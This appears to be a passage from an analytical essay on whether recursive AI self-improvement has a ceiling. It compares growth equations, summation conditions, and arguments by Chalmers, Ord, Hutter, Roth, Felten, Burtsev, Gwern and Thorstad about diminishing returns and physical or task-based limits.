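McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that the total of exponentially shrinking increases approaches a limit, and Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum increase, δ. The objection's arithmetic is correct, though it depends on how fast the increases shrink. The reply is also correct, since n steps of at least δ add up to at least n times δ, which exceeds any given number once n is large enough.

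The reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but defining δ does not establish that gains of at least that size will continue. For that, the argument relies on a separate premise that every system in the sequence will create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. Chalmers accepts that one can question this premise, but says McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. That seems a little too quick, because the formal point does show why the premise needs evidence of its own, even though it doesn't show that the premise is false.

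McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that he relies on an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to AI somewhat above the human level, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods after that. Another worry is that a process of small improvements might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve. Chalmers answers that there are very many ways to vary a design, and that a designer can also jump to a promising design some distance away instead of moving step by step.

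These considerations make it more plausible that some improvement will always be available, but they are much weaker evidence about how large each improvement will be. A designer with endless new methods could still find that each one brings half as much improvement as the last.

An example from Chalmers shows how little the form of the argument proves. A teacher in one of his audiences suggested replacing machines with teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and thinks the limits of the human brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. He adds that defenders of the original argument can say AI design is different. That may be true, but it is a claim about AI design that doesn't follow from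 the argument's form.

The remaining disagreement is about whether steps of at least δ stay available. Chalmers says he was disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later addressed such assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the growth assumptions behind a singularity lack sufficient support, even given Chalmers's defence.

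If the gains eventually fall below every positive δ, Chalmers's argument no longer works, but the total may still be infinite. Gains of 1/n, for example, fall below every positive δ, yet their sum grows without limit. To establish a ceiling, a sceptic has to show that the gains shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

### When generations also get shorter

By Ord's theorem, mentioned earlier, the level becomes infinite by some definite date exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not.

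If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, so their gains add up to a finite total. If the times do have a finite sum, all the generations finish by a definite date, and the level by then is the starting level plus the sum of all the gains. That level is finite exactly when the gains have a finite sum.

The two conditions are independent, so there are four combinations.

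| | Gains have no finite sum | Gains have a finite sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation times have a finite sum** | The level becomes infinite by a definite date | The level reaches its ceiling by a definite date |
| **Generation times have no finite sum** | The level passes any given number eventually, but is finite at every date | The level approaches its ceiling forever without reaching it |

Progress can accelerate all the way to the ceiling even when the total gain is finite. Suppose the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The first generation takes nine months and each later one takes a quarter as long as the one before, so all of them together take a year. The system is halfway to its ceiling after nine months and three quarters of the way after eleven and a quarter. Each gain is half as large as the last but takes a quarter of the time, so the gain per month doubles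 with every generation. Improvement stops at the end of the year, when the system reaches its ceiling.

The tests for whether the sum of the gains is finite, including the logarithmic ladder, also apply to the sum of the generation times. Ord calls the requirement that the total time be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.

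Small differences in how fast the generation times shrink can matter more than enormous differences in the gains. In one of Ord's examples, generation n takes a time of 1/n, and each generation multiplies the capability A by 2ᴬ. Capability grows extraordinarily fast but is finite at every date. In another, the generation times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/nᵖ with p = 1.01, and generation n adds only 1/n to capability, yet capability reaches infinity in a finite time.

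If the unit of time is a year, the second process's total gain becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. A third process also gains 1/n per generation, but its generations last exactly 1/n years. Its total gain always equals the number of years elapsed, so it gains an average of one unit per year and its total never becomes infinite. After a million generations, both processes have gained 14.4 units, the second in 13.5 years and the third in 14.4.

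Ord doubts that any real process could satisfy the Zeno condition, because he thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the thirtieth must take about 0.03 seconds. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out the upper row of the table. The level then cannot become infinite in a finite time, and a system whose gains have a finite sum approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

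## Which growth equations level off and which only slow down

To test whether gains have a finite total, one needs a list of gains, and nobody has a list for systems that do not exist yet. Most models of self-improvement therefore start from an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dI/dt = f(I)

Here I is capability on some chosen scale, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and f gives that rate for each level of capability. If f(10) = 2, a system at level 10 is improving by 2 units per unit of time. The function f describes all the feedback, because better systems improve faster if f increases with I and more slowly if it decreases.

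### When the rate reaches zero

A system that starts out improving has a ceiling exactly when f falls to zero at some finite level above the start.

Suppose the improvement rate f is positive from the starting level up to a level K, and zero at K. The system then rises toward K. It cannot pass K because improvement stops there, and it cannot settle at a lower level because the rate there is still positive. Walsh's halving sequence works this way in discrete steps. Each generation gains half the distance between its level and 2, so the gain is positive below 2 and zero at 2.

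Suppose f is positive at every level above the start, which Ord calls the positivity condition. Between the start and any target level, f has a smallest value, and that value is above zero. The system always improves at least that fast, so it reaches the target in a finite time. To find how long this takes, Ord splits the range into tiny steps, divides the size of each step by the rate at that level, and adds up the results.

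The argument assumes that f has no sudden jumps and that the rate depends only on the level. Progress can also stop because outside support is running out. If a laboratory starts by gaining 10 points a year, and its budget and rate of progress both halve every year, it will gain only about 14.4 points in total, even if its field has no ceiling.

Growth has a ceiling only if its rate reaches zero at some finite level. If f(I) = 1/I, the rate approaches zero as I increases but stays positive at every finite level, so there is no ceiling.

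### Three curves that level off

The simplest equation with a ceiling makes the rate proportional to the remaining gap:

dI/dt = k(K − I)

The gap shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of time, which gives the solution

I = K − (K − I₀)e^(−kt),

where I₀ is the starting level. The gain in each period is a fixed share of the gap, so the gains shrink by the same ratio, q = e^(−k). This is the geometric series in continuous time. Setting K = 2, I₀ = 1 and k = 0.693 gives Walsh's levels of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 at times 1, 2 and 3.

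On this curve progress is fastest at the very beginning, which doesn't fit a technology that accelerates before it slows. The logistic equation allows for both phases:

dI/dt = kI(1 − I/K)

While I is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As I approaches K, the bracket approaches zero, and so does the growth rate. Growth is fastest at K/2, the inflection point, where the curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards. The ratio of the level to the remaining gap, I/(K − I), grows exponentially throughout. So if a system's odds of success double at regular intervals, its accuracy follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

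Suppose K is 1,000, the system starts at 1, and k is 0.693, so the level almost doubles each period at first. The level is 31 after five periods, 506 after ten, 970 after fifteen and 999 after twenty. The largest gain, about 167, comes in the tenth period. The next four gains are about 166, 132, 87 and 51, and after that the ratio of each gain to the previous one approaches one half. Someone who measured only the first five periods would see gains that nearly double each time.

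In both equations the gap eventually shrinks by a fixed ratio. It can also shrink much more slowly. Consider

dI/dt = c(K − I)^m

with m above 1. If m is 2, halving the gap cuts the rate to a quarter, so each halving of the gap takes twice as long as the one before. The gap then shrinks roughly as 1/t, and for other values of m above 1 it shrinks as a power of time, t^(−1/(m−1)). The table shows how long a system that starts at 0, with a ceiling of 1 and an initial rate of 1, takes to cover most of the distance.

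| Rate of improvement | Time to 50% of the ceiling | To 90% | To 99% | To 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − I)^0.5 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| 1 − I | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| (1 − I)² | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| (1 − I)³ | 1.5 | 49.5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

All four systems have the same ceiling. The system in the top row reaches it at time 2 and stops. Any system with m below 1 also reaches its ceiling and stops, though not necessarily at time 2. The other three keep approaching the ceiling but never reach it, and the bottom one is so slow that, for most purposes, its ceiling can be treated as 0.99.

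For m above 1, the gain in period n eventually shrinks like 1/nᵖ, with p = m/(m − 1). Since p is always above 1, the gains add up to a finite total. With m = 2, they shrink like 1/n². With m = 11, they shrink like 1/n¹·¹, the series that takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ terms to reach 99% of its limit.

### Slowing down forever without a ceiling

If dI/dt = 1/I, a system that is twice as capable improves half as fast, but its capability I still grows without limit, as the square root of time. Starting from 1, it passes 1,400 by time one million, when the rate of improvement has fallen to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

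In a more severe case from Ord's table of growth rates, f is e^(−I), so every extra unit of capability divides the rate by about 2.7. Capability then grows as the logarithm of time. The table compares these two equations with one that has a ceiling of 15, all starting from 1.

| Rate of improvement | Level at time 100 | At 10,000 | At 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | 14.2 | 141 | 1,414 | none |
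| e^(−I) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | none |
| (15 − I)/14 | 14.99 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

At time one million, the logarithmic system is still behind the one with the ceiling. It passes level 15 at about time 3.3 million.

The computer scientist Aaron Roth used a toy model to examine how strongly returns must diminish to prevent an intelligence explosion. In the model, research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, which is a function of the research accumulated so far, R. If intelligence equals R, returns don't diminish and intelligence grows exponentially. In discrete steps, it doubles each time and has 302 digits after 1,000 steps. If intelligence is the square root of R, it grows only linearly, and if it is the cube root, it grows as the square root of time. If it is the logarithm of R, it is still below 17 at time one million.

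Even the logarithmic version has no ceiling. In terms of intelligence alone, the growth rate is I × e^(−I), which is positive at every level above zero. Intelligence reaches 30 after about 370 billion units of time.

Roth concludes that an exponential explosion requires AI research to have no diminishing returns, which he doubts. That requirement follows within the model, but it depends on his benchmark for "no diminishing returns", which is that each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence. If each unit instead made the system 10% more intelligent, intelligence would become infinite after about 10.5 units of time. Percentage improvements are common enough in engineering that we can't dismiss this alternative as an extreme case.

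The computer scientist Ed Felten made a related argument in a piece published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. Felten supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence produces only linear growth in its ability to design other machines. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line.

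The rate in this equation rises as the system improves, so diminishing returns don't imply a slowdown here. Felten's equation for intelligence is the same as Roth's equation for accumulated research in the logarithmic case. If both quantities start at 2 and the constant is 1, both reach about 15.5 million at time one million. Felten calls that number intelligence, while Roth takes its logarithm, which is 16.6.

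Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess in this way but says that nobody can know. Other technologies have behaved differently. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that Intel increased its research spending exponentially and got exponential growth in chip speed, which doubled in less time than the spending did. He lists many such records, some exponential and some not, and argues that no single law of returns covers them all.

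Chess does have a ceiling because, as Hutter noted, there is a best possible way to play. That limit comes from the game, not from Felten's equation. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) estimates how high it is. A player who makes a mistake in only half of games would draw the other half against a perfect opponent and so score at least 25%, which puts the perfect opponent at most about 200 Elo points ahead. Felten used research on how often the best programs erred to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600, when the strongest programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. Programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so he expected the growth to stop within a few years. On these figures, f stays near 50 points a year for decades and then drops to zero, and the earlier ratings give little sign of the drop.

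### The economists' equation for ideas

Many recent models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology grows. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

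With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. The feedback comes from letting AI do the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the available computing power, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, only the last factor changes, so the equation for A's growth raises A to the power 1 + λ − β. This power is called the feedback exponent. Better software supplies more labour, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which subtracts β.

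| Relation between β and λ | Feedback exponent | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| β is smaller | above 1 | infinite within a finite time |
| They are equal | 1 | exponential |
| β is larger | below 1 | a power of time, t^(1/(β−λ)) |

If β is larger than λ, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and efficiency grows linearly with time. With β = 2.5, each takes four times as long, and efficiency grows as the square root of time. No choice of λ and β produces a ceiling, because the growth rate is proportional to a power of efficiency, which is positive at every finite level even when the exponent is negative. Anyone who uses this equation therefore assumes there is no ceiling before looking at any data, and has to add another term to get one.

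When economists and forecasters write that self-improvement might fizzle out, they therefore often mean only that growth would stop accelerating, which does not imply a limited total. Suppose capability doubles every year, then every three months for two years, then every year again. Capability grows 256-fold during the two fast years, and it keeps growing exponentially after the acceleration ends. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses several reasons why an acceleration in AI capabilities might fizzle out in this sense, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. METR does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

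Capability can grow without limit even if it cannot become infinite by a definite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if the feedback exponent is 1 or less and the constant in front of it is bounded. Exponential growth and growth as the square root of time both meet that condition, and neither has a ceiling. The paper also derives limits on improvement from a data centre's power supply, cooling and bandwidth, but those limits apply to the rate for a given level of capability. If the greatest possible rate is proportional to capability, a data centre with a fixed power supply could still support exponential growth forever. The paper's proposed safety controls can impose a true ceiling, for as long as they work, by forcing the growth rate to zero at a level that the operator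 chooses.

Ord also distinguishes limits on speed from limits on capability. A system that can gain at most a certain amount per year can grow no faster than linearly, while one that can gain at most a certain percentage per year can grow exponentially but no faster. He thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely cause of such speed limits.

### Chain reactions that die out

Yudkowsky introduces the subject with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on a multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. For self-improvement, the corresponding number is the gain ratio, q. If each gain triggers another q times its size, the gains form a geometric series, so for q below 1 the total is 1/(1 − q) times the first gain.

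This multiplier measures how much feedback amplifies an improvement that comes from outside the loop, such as a discovery by a human researcher. At q = 0.9, the discovery's total effect levels off at ten times its direct effect.

If people keep making discoveries at a steady rate, however, the gain per generation settles while capability keeps rising. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reaction in Chicago by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the number of neutrons rose after each pull and, while k was below 1, settled at a new steady level. Capability doesn't settle in this way because improvements to software mostly stay, whereas neutrons disappear when atoms absorb them. Suppose people contribute 1 unit in every generation and q is 0.9. The total gains per generation are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10, so capability ends up growing by about 10 units per generation,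 without limit. For capability to have a ceiling in this model, the contributions from outside must also have a finite total.

The multiplication factor, k, also doesn't determine the speed. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms emit after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that it would have taken a tenth of a second if prompt neutrons, which are emitted immediately, had given the same k on their own.

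Yudkowsky uses the pile to sort opinions about self-improvement into three groups, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. He calls the group with k below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". Its supporters might argue that an AI system that invests work w in improving itself gets a return of only log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence is 6.90776, 6.91464, 6.91465, so it almost stops growing after two rounds.

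The sequence converges because the system adds each return to the original work only once. If the system keeps working at a rate equal to its ability, as in Roth's model, the accumulated work grows without limit, and so does its logarithm. Both calculations assume logarithmic returns, but only the first has a ceiling. Arguing for a fizzle therefore requires explaining why the system would stop working or why further work would achieve nothing. Roth's model is enough to support the weaker claim that progress would be extremely slow.

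### Explosive growth up to a ceiling

Suppose capability follows

dI/dt = I²(1 − I/1000)

and starts at 1. Without the bracket, the feedback exponent would be 2 and capability would become infinite at time 1. The bracket brings the rate to zero at 1,000, so the system has a ceiling there.

| Level | Time to reach it with the ceiling | Time without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
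| 100 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 500 | 1.005 | 0.998 |
| 990 | 1.010 | 0.999 |

The system takes about 0.90 units of time to reach 10 and about 0.10 more to reach 500. If the unit is ten years, capability rises tenfold in the first nine years and then fiftyfold in about one more. It is still below 50 three months before it reaches 500, and it passes 990 about three weeks after.

The two columns are almost identical until the level is well above 100, because at 100 the bracket has reduced the rate by only a tenth. Progress is fastest at two thirds of the ceiling, where the rate is almost 150,000 times the initial one. On a logistic curve, progress is fastest earlier, at half the ceiling. Growth that is still accelerating may therefore have already covered most of the distance to the ceiling.

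Ord's general recipe for such curves is to take any growth rule, even an explosive one, and subtract a damping term that is negligible at first but eventually catches up with it. The ceiling is the level at which the two are equal. He thinks a real intelligence explosion might begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens the generation time. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it would level off as capability approached some limit.

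### Feedback against a hardening frontier

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a ceiling and a feedback loop in one model and separates their effects. Burtsev measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale by how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of research tasks. Its growth rate is the product of three factors: baseline research productivity, the ease of making further progress, and a boost from the AI systems already in use. The boost is delayed because an improvement must go through testing, training and deployment before it speeds up research.

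The balance between feedback and difficulty depends on two rates. Recursive gain is the proportional increase in research productivity from the AI help that each extra unit of capability provides, counting only help that gets through the development process. Frontier hardness is the proportional loss of productivity as each extra unit uses up the easier improvements. Burtsev divides the first by the second to get a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles; if it is below 1, the effects die away. METR's researchers and their co-authors derived a closely related threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

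Without the delay, R also shows whether progress is speeding up or slowing down on the model's scale. It equals 1 where the growth rate peaks, so progress passes an inflection point when R falls below 1, but improvement continues.

In the main examples, Burtsev sets the ceiling at 1 and makes the ease of progress proportional to (1 − x)². Without feedback, x approaches the ceiling slowly, following the power law described earlier. He then adds feedback of increasing strength, with a delay of half a year.

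| Strength of feedback, a | Years to half the ceiling | Years to 80% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev uses these two levels as illustrative thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence. At the strongest setting, the interval between them falls from 72 years to less than six months, but the ceiling is the same in every row. The boost multiplies the growth rate by a finite number, and the growth rate at the ceiling is zero, so no amount of feedback can carry the system past it.

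Feedback can make a large difference without becoming self-amplifying. At a = 0.5, R stays below 1, but the system reaches 80% of the ceiling about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. At a = 3, R exceeds 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. Growth slows for the rest of the climb, but the system keeps the advantage it gained. It reaches 99% of the ceiling in about 180 years, compared with 2,376 without feedback.

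Because of the delay, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of about R per delay period, however much effort goes into research. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months. Shortening the development cycle relaxes this limit but, like stronger feedback, does not change the ceiling.

R can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 for each one. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own feedback, and each also gains half a unit of improvement from every unit the other makes. Their combined R is 1.1, so successive improvements would shrink in either laboratory alone but grow when the two share them.

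The years in the table depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline so that the system without feedback would reach the halfway point in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts. Nobody has directly measured the strength of feedback or how quickly progress at the frontier gets harder. The ceiling is also an assumption. Burtsev treats it as the limit of one research paradigm, which a new architecture or training method could raise. For example, a system with a = 3 that has reached 0.9 has an R of about 0.15, and its progress is slowing. If a breakthrough then doubles the ceiling to 2, R rises to about 1.65 and improvements start to amplify again.

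## Where a ceiling could come from and how high it might be

A growth equation levels off only if someone puts a ceiling into it, so the argument for a ceiling has to come from outside the equation. If a system improves its software but never gets more hardware, its total gains are limited because a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. One kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² of them, a number with 2,467 digits, but on any given scale one of those programs scores at least as high as all the rest, and the system can't improve beyond that score.

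This argument doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. The best program might be slightly better than today's or a trillion times better. To estimate the height, we need to know what sets the limit, which could be the task, the amount of work the task needs, or the physics of computers.

### The best result a task allows

Hutter imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. A program can easily learn perfect play by playing against itself, and after that no increase in speed or intelligence will improve its results. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no existing computer could carry it out. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player, in which case Go programs could approach the ceiling of perfect play but never reach it.

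Prediction has a ceiling when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and earlier tosses give no clue to the next one. The best policy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. A predictor with only this information cannot reduce the remaining 30% error, but a system that could film the coin as it left the thrower's hand might do much better.

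Ord makes a similar point about intelligence in general. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that favoured its opponent, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents.

Each of these ceilings applies to one task. A program that has mastered tic-tac-toe can move on to chess, and Hutter notes that the real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit. A ceiling on general ability would have to hold across all the tasks that matter.

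### The least work a task needs

A program that already gets perfect results can still improve by doing less work. The minimum amount of work the task requires sets a ceiling on the program's efficiency.

A list of n items can start in n! different orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a program sorts the list by comparing two items at a time, each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. In the worst case the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which is 22 for ten items and about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort, invented in 1945, never needs more than about 18.95 million comparisons for a million items, so no later method that sorts by comparisons can reduce that worst case by more than 2.4%.

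Another example is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links every point in a network. An algorithm generally has to read every possible connection, because any it skipped might have been short enough to change the answer. The work must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of possible connections. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached this rate in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. For decades, nobody knew whether an algorithm could reach it without random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had found such an algorithm, and that they credited the main ideas to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

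Later algorithms can reduce the number of operations per connection, but the total will still grow in proportion to the input. The last step to this limit was also small in practice, because Bernard Chazelle's algorithm from 2000, which also avoids random choices, was already within a factor of it. That factor grows extremely slowly and stays below 5 for any network a computer could store.

Minimums like these hold only under particular rules. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that a program designed to sort numbers can escape the limit on comparisons by sorting them digit by digit. Its work then grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

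Gwern mainly disputes the argument that AI cannot be much more capable than people because many important problems are intractable for any computer. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, the time that known exact methods need grows exponentially with the number of cities. Gwern replies that people rarely need an exact answer to the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities in one instance, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

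Intractability did little to hold back progress on that route, but progress there has a low ceiling, since no later program can shorten it by even 0.05%. Gwern also notes that faster code and specialised chips let a program handle larger problems, and that people can sometimes change the problem. For example, a warehouse can put barcodes on the floor instead of waiting for robots that navigate as well as people. These replies seriously weaken the case for a general ceiling near human ability, but they are compatible with a higher one.

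### Physical limits on computing

Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. A joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

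Forethought also estimates how far the world could increase the energy it supplies to AI chips.

| Source of extra computing power | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips, current technology | 200-fold | engineering estimate by the research group Epoch AI |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 3-million-fold | minimum energy for erasing bits |
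| More chips, powered on Earth | 300,000-fold | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy from solar power |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 3 × 10¹⁴-fold | a further billionfold increase in energy |

Gains in chip efficiency and chip numbers multiply, so the limits on those gains multiply as well. Even Landauer's limit is not final, because it doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

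Beyond the solar system, growth is limited more in speed than in its eventual total. Ord notes that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and that growth there would be slow and cubic. Cubic growth can continue while there is still matter to reach, but a civilisation might spend a very long time on the plateau set by its own star.

Some economic models include such limits. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency fall as each approaches a maximum, which users can set to match their own beliefs.

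Progress could also stop far below the physical limits. Ord suggests that the best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network much worse than the best algorithm. The available training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. The starting system might have flaws that its successors cannot overcome. In that case, two self-improving systems could level off at different levels of capability on the same hardware.

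### Hutter's upper bound on intelligence

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg turned this definition into the measure described earlier, whose formula for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. AIXI, the top scorer, is incomputable, so real systems can approach its score but never reach it.

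The bound comes from how Hutter and Legg defined the measure, as a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1. A system could become far better at complicated tasks while its score barely rose, because an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10³⁰ times less weight.

The more informative question is how far below the maximum people are. Hutter doubts that we are close to it but cannot rule it out. He points out that behaviour which once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible when the person's goals were correctly understood. If people are close to the maximum, advanced AI would differ from us mainly in its speed and the information available to it. We could then understand a society of such systems by watching a recording of it in slow motion.

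Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. He quotes with approval a related point from McDermott, a sceptic, that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible. The first species to build a civilisation probably had little more intelligence than it needed. These are good reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed ours, but they don't show whether the ceiling is 10% or a million times higher.

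Chalmers adds that speed and numbers could make up for a limit on quality. He imagines a being that does the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so this being would think at least 158 million times as fast as the project's scientists did. Chalmers would rank it at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

Hutter's analysis suggests some limits to how much speed and numbers help. A faster agent has more time to think about each observation but receives less new information per hour of its own time, and there may be only so much it can work out from limited information. He also sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is. The Manhattan Project spent much of its time enriching uranium, which faster thinking would not have shortened by a factor of millions. Speed and numbers would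 help most with work that is mainly thinking, such as mathematics or writing software.

### When rising difficulty becomes a ceiling

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that a "complexity brake" slows science. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating progress to bring about a singularity by 2045. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say the brain is becoming harder to understand as scientists learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

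Allen and Greaves's conclusion was about timing. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises it as a claim that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, because the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. In an extract reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they accept that a singularity "might one day occur". AI has since advanced mainly through software built from scratch, which depends much less on progress in neuroscience.

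Whether rising difficulty produces a ceiling depends on how much effort goes into overcoming it. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes a team one year, and each later discovery takes twice as much work as the one before. A team of constant size never stops making discoveries, like the earlier laboratory whose generations kept getting longer. If the team instead halves every year, its total work never exceeds what the original team would do in two years, so it makes the first discovery but never finishes the second.

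Rising difficulty therefore leads to a ceiling if the total effort is finite, or if some further step is impossible however much effort goes into it. Complexity can also cause a ceiling by introducing faults. Suppose each new component adds one unit of capability but also creates faults that remove a hundredth of a unit for every component already there. After 100 components, adding another brings no benefit, though a simpler design would raise that ceiling. Ord mentions that this kind of strain could stop a system from improving well before it reached an optimal design.

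*Complexity no Bar to AI* also discusses a model from the writer Ramez Naam in which self-improvement levels off. A system of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of creating a system rises with the square of its intelligence. The system of intelligence 2 can do twice as much work as its creator, so it can create a system of intelligence only √8, or about 2.83. The next systems reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the sequence approaches 4.

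Gwern objects that the model assumes fixed resources. If every generation had four times as much computing power, and so did four times as much work, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 16. More time would also help. In the standard period, a system of intelligence 4 can only create a successor of equal intelligence, but in twice that time it could create one of intelligence 5.66. The model has a ceiling because difficulty rises while the work allowed per generation stays fixed.

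### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could sustain explosive growth. He is arguing about the speed of growth, and most of his reasons would not imply a bounded total even if they were correct.

He begins by arguing that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. That justifies low confidence in an explosion, but it has no bearing on whether a ceiling exists. The claim that the gains have a finite total also needs evidence.

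Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at the usual pace because companies spent far more on research. A pond contains a finite number of fish, so the comparison suggests a ceiling, but the figures show only that each new drug or chip improvement takes more research than the last.

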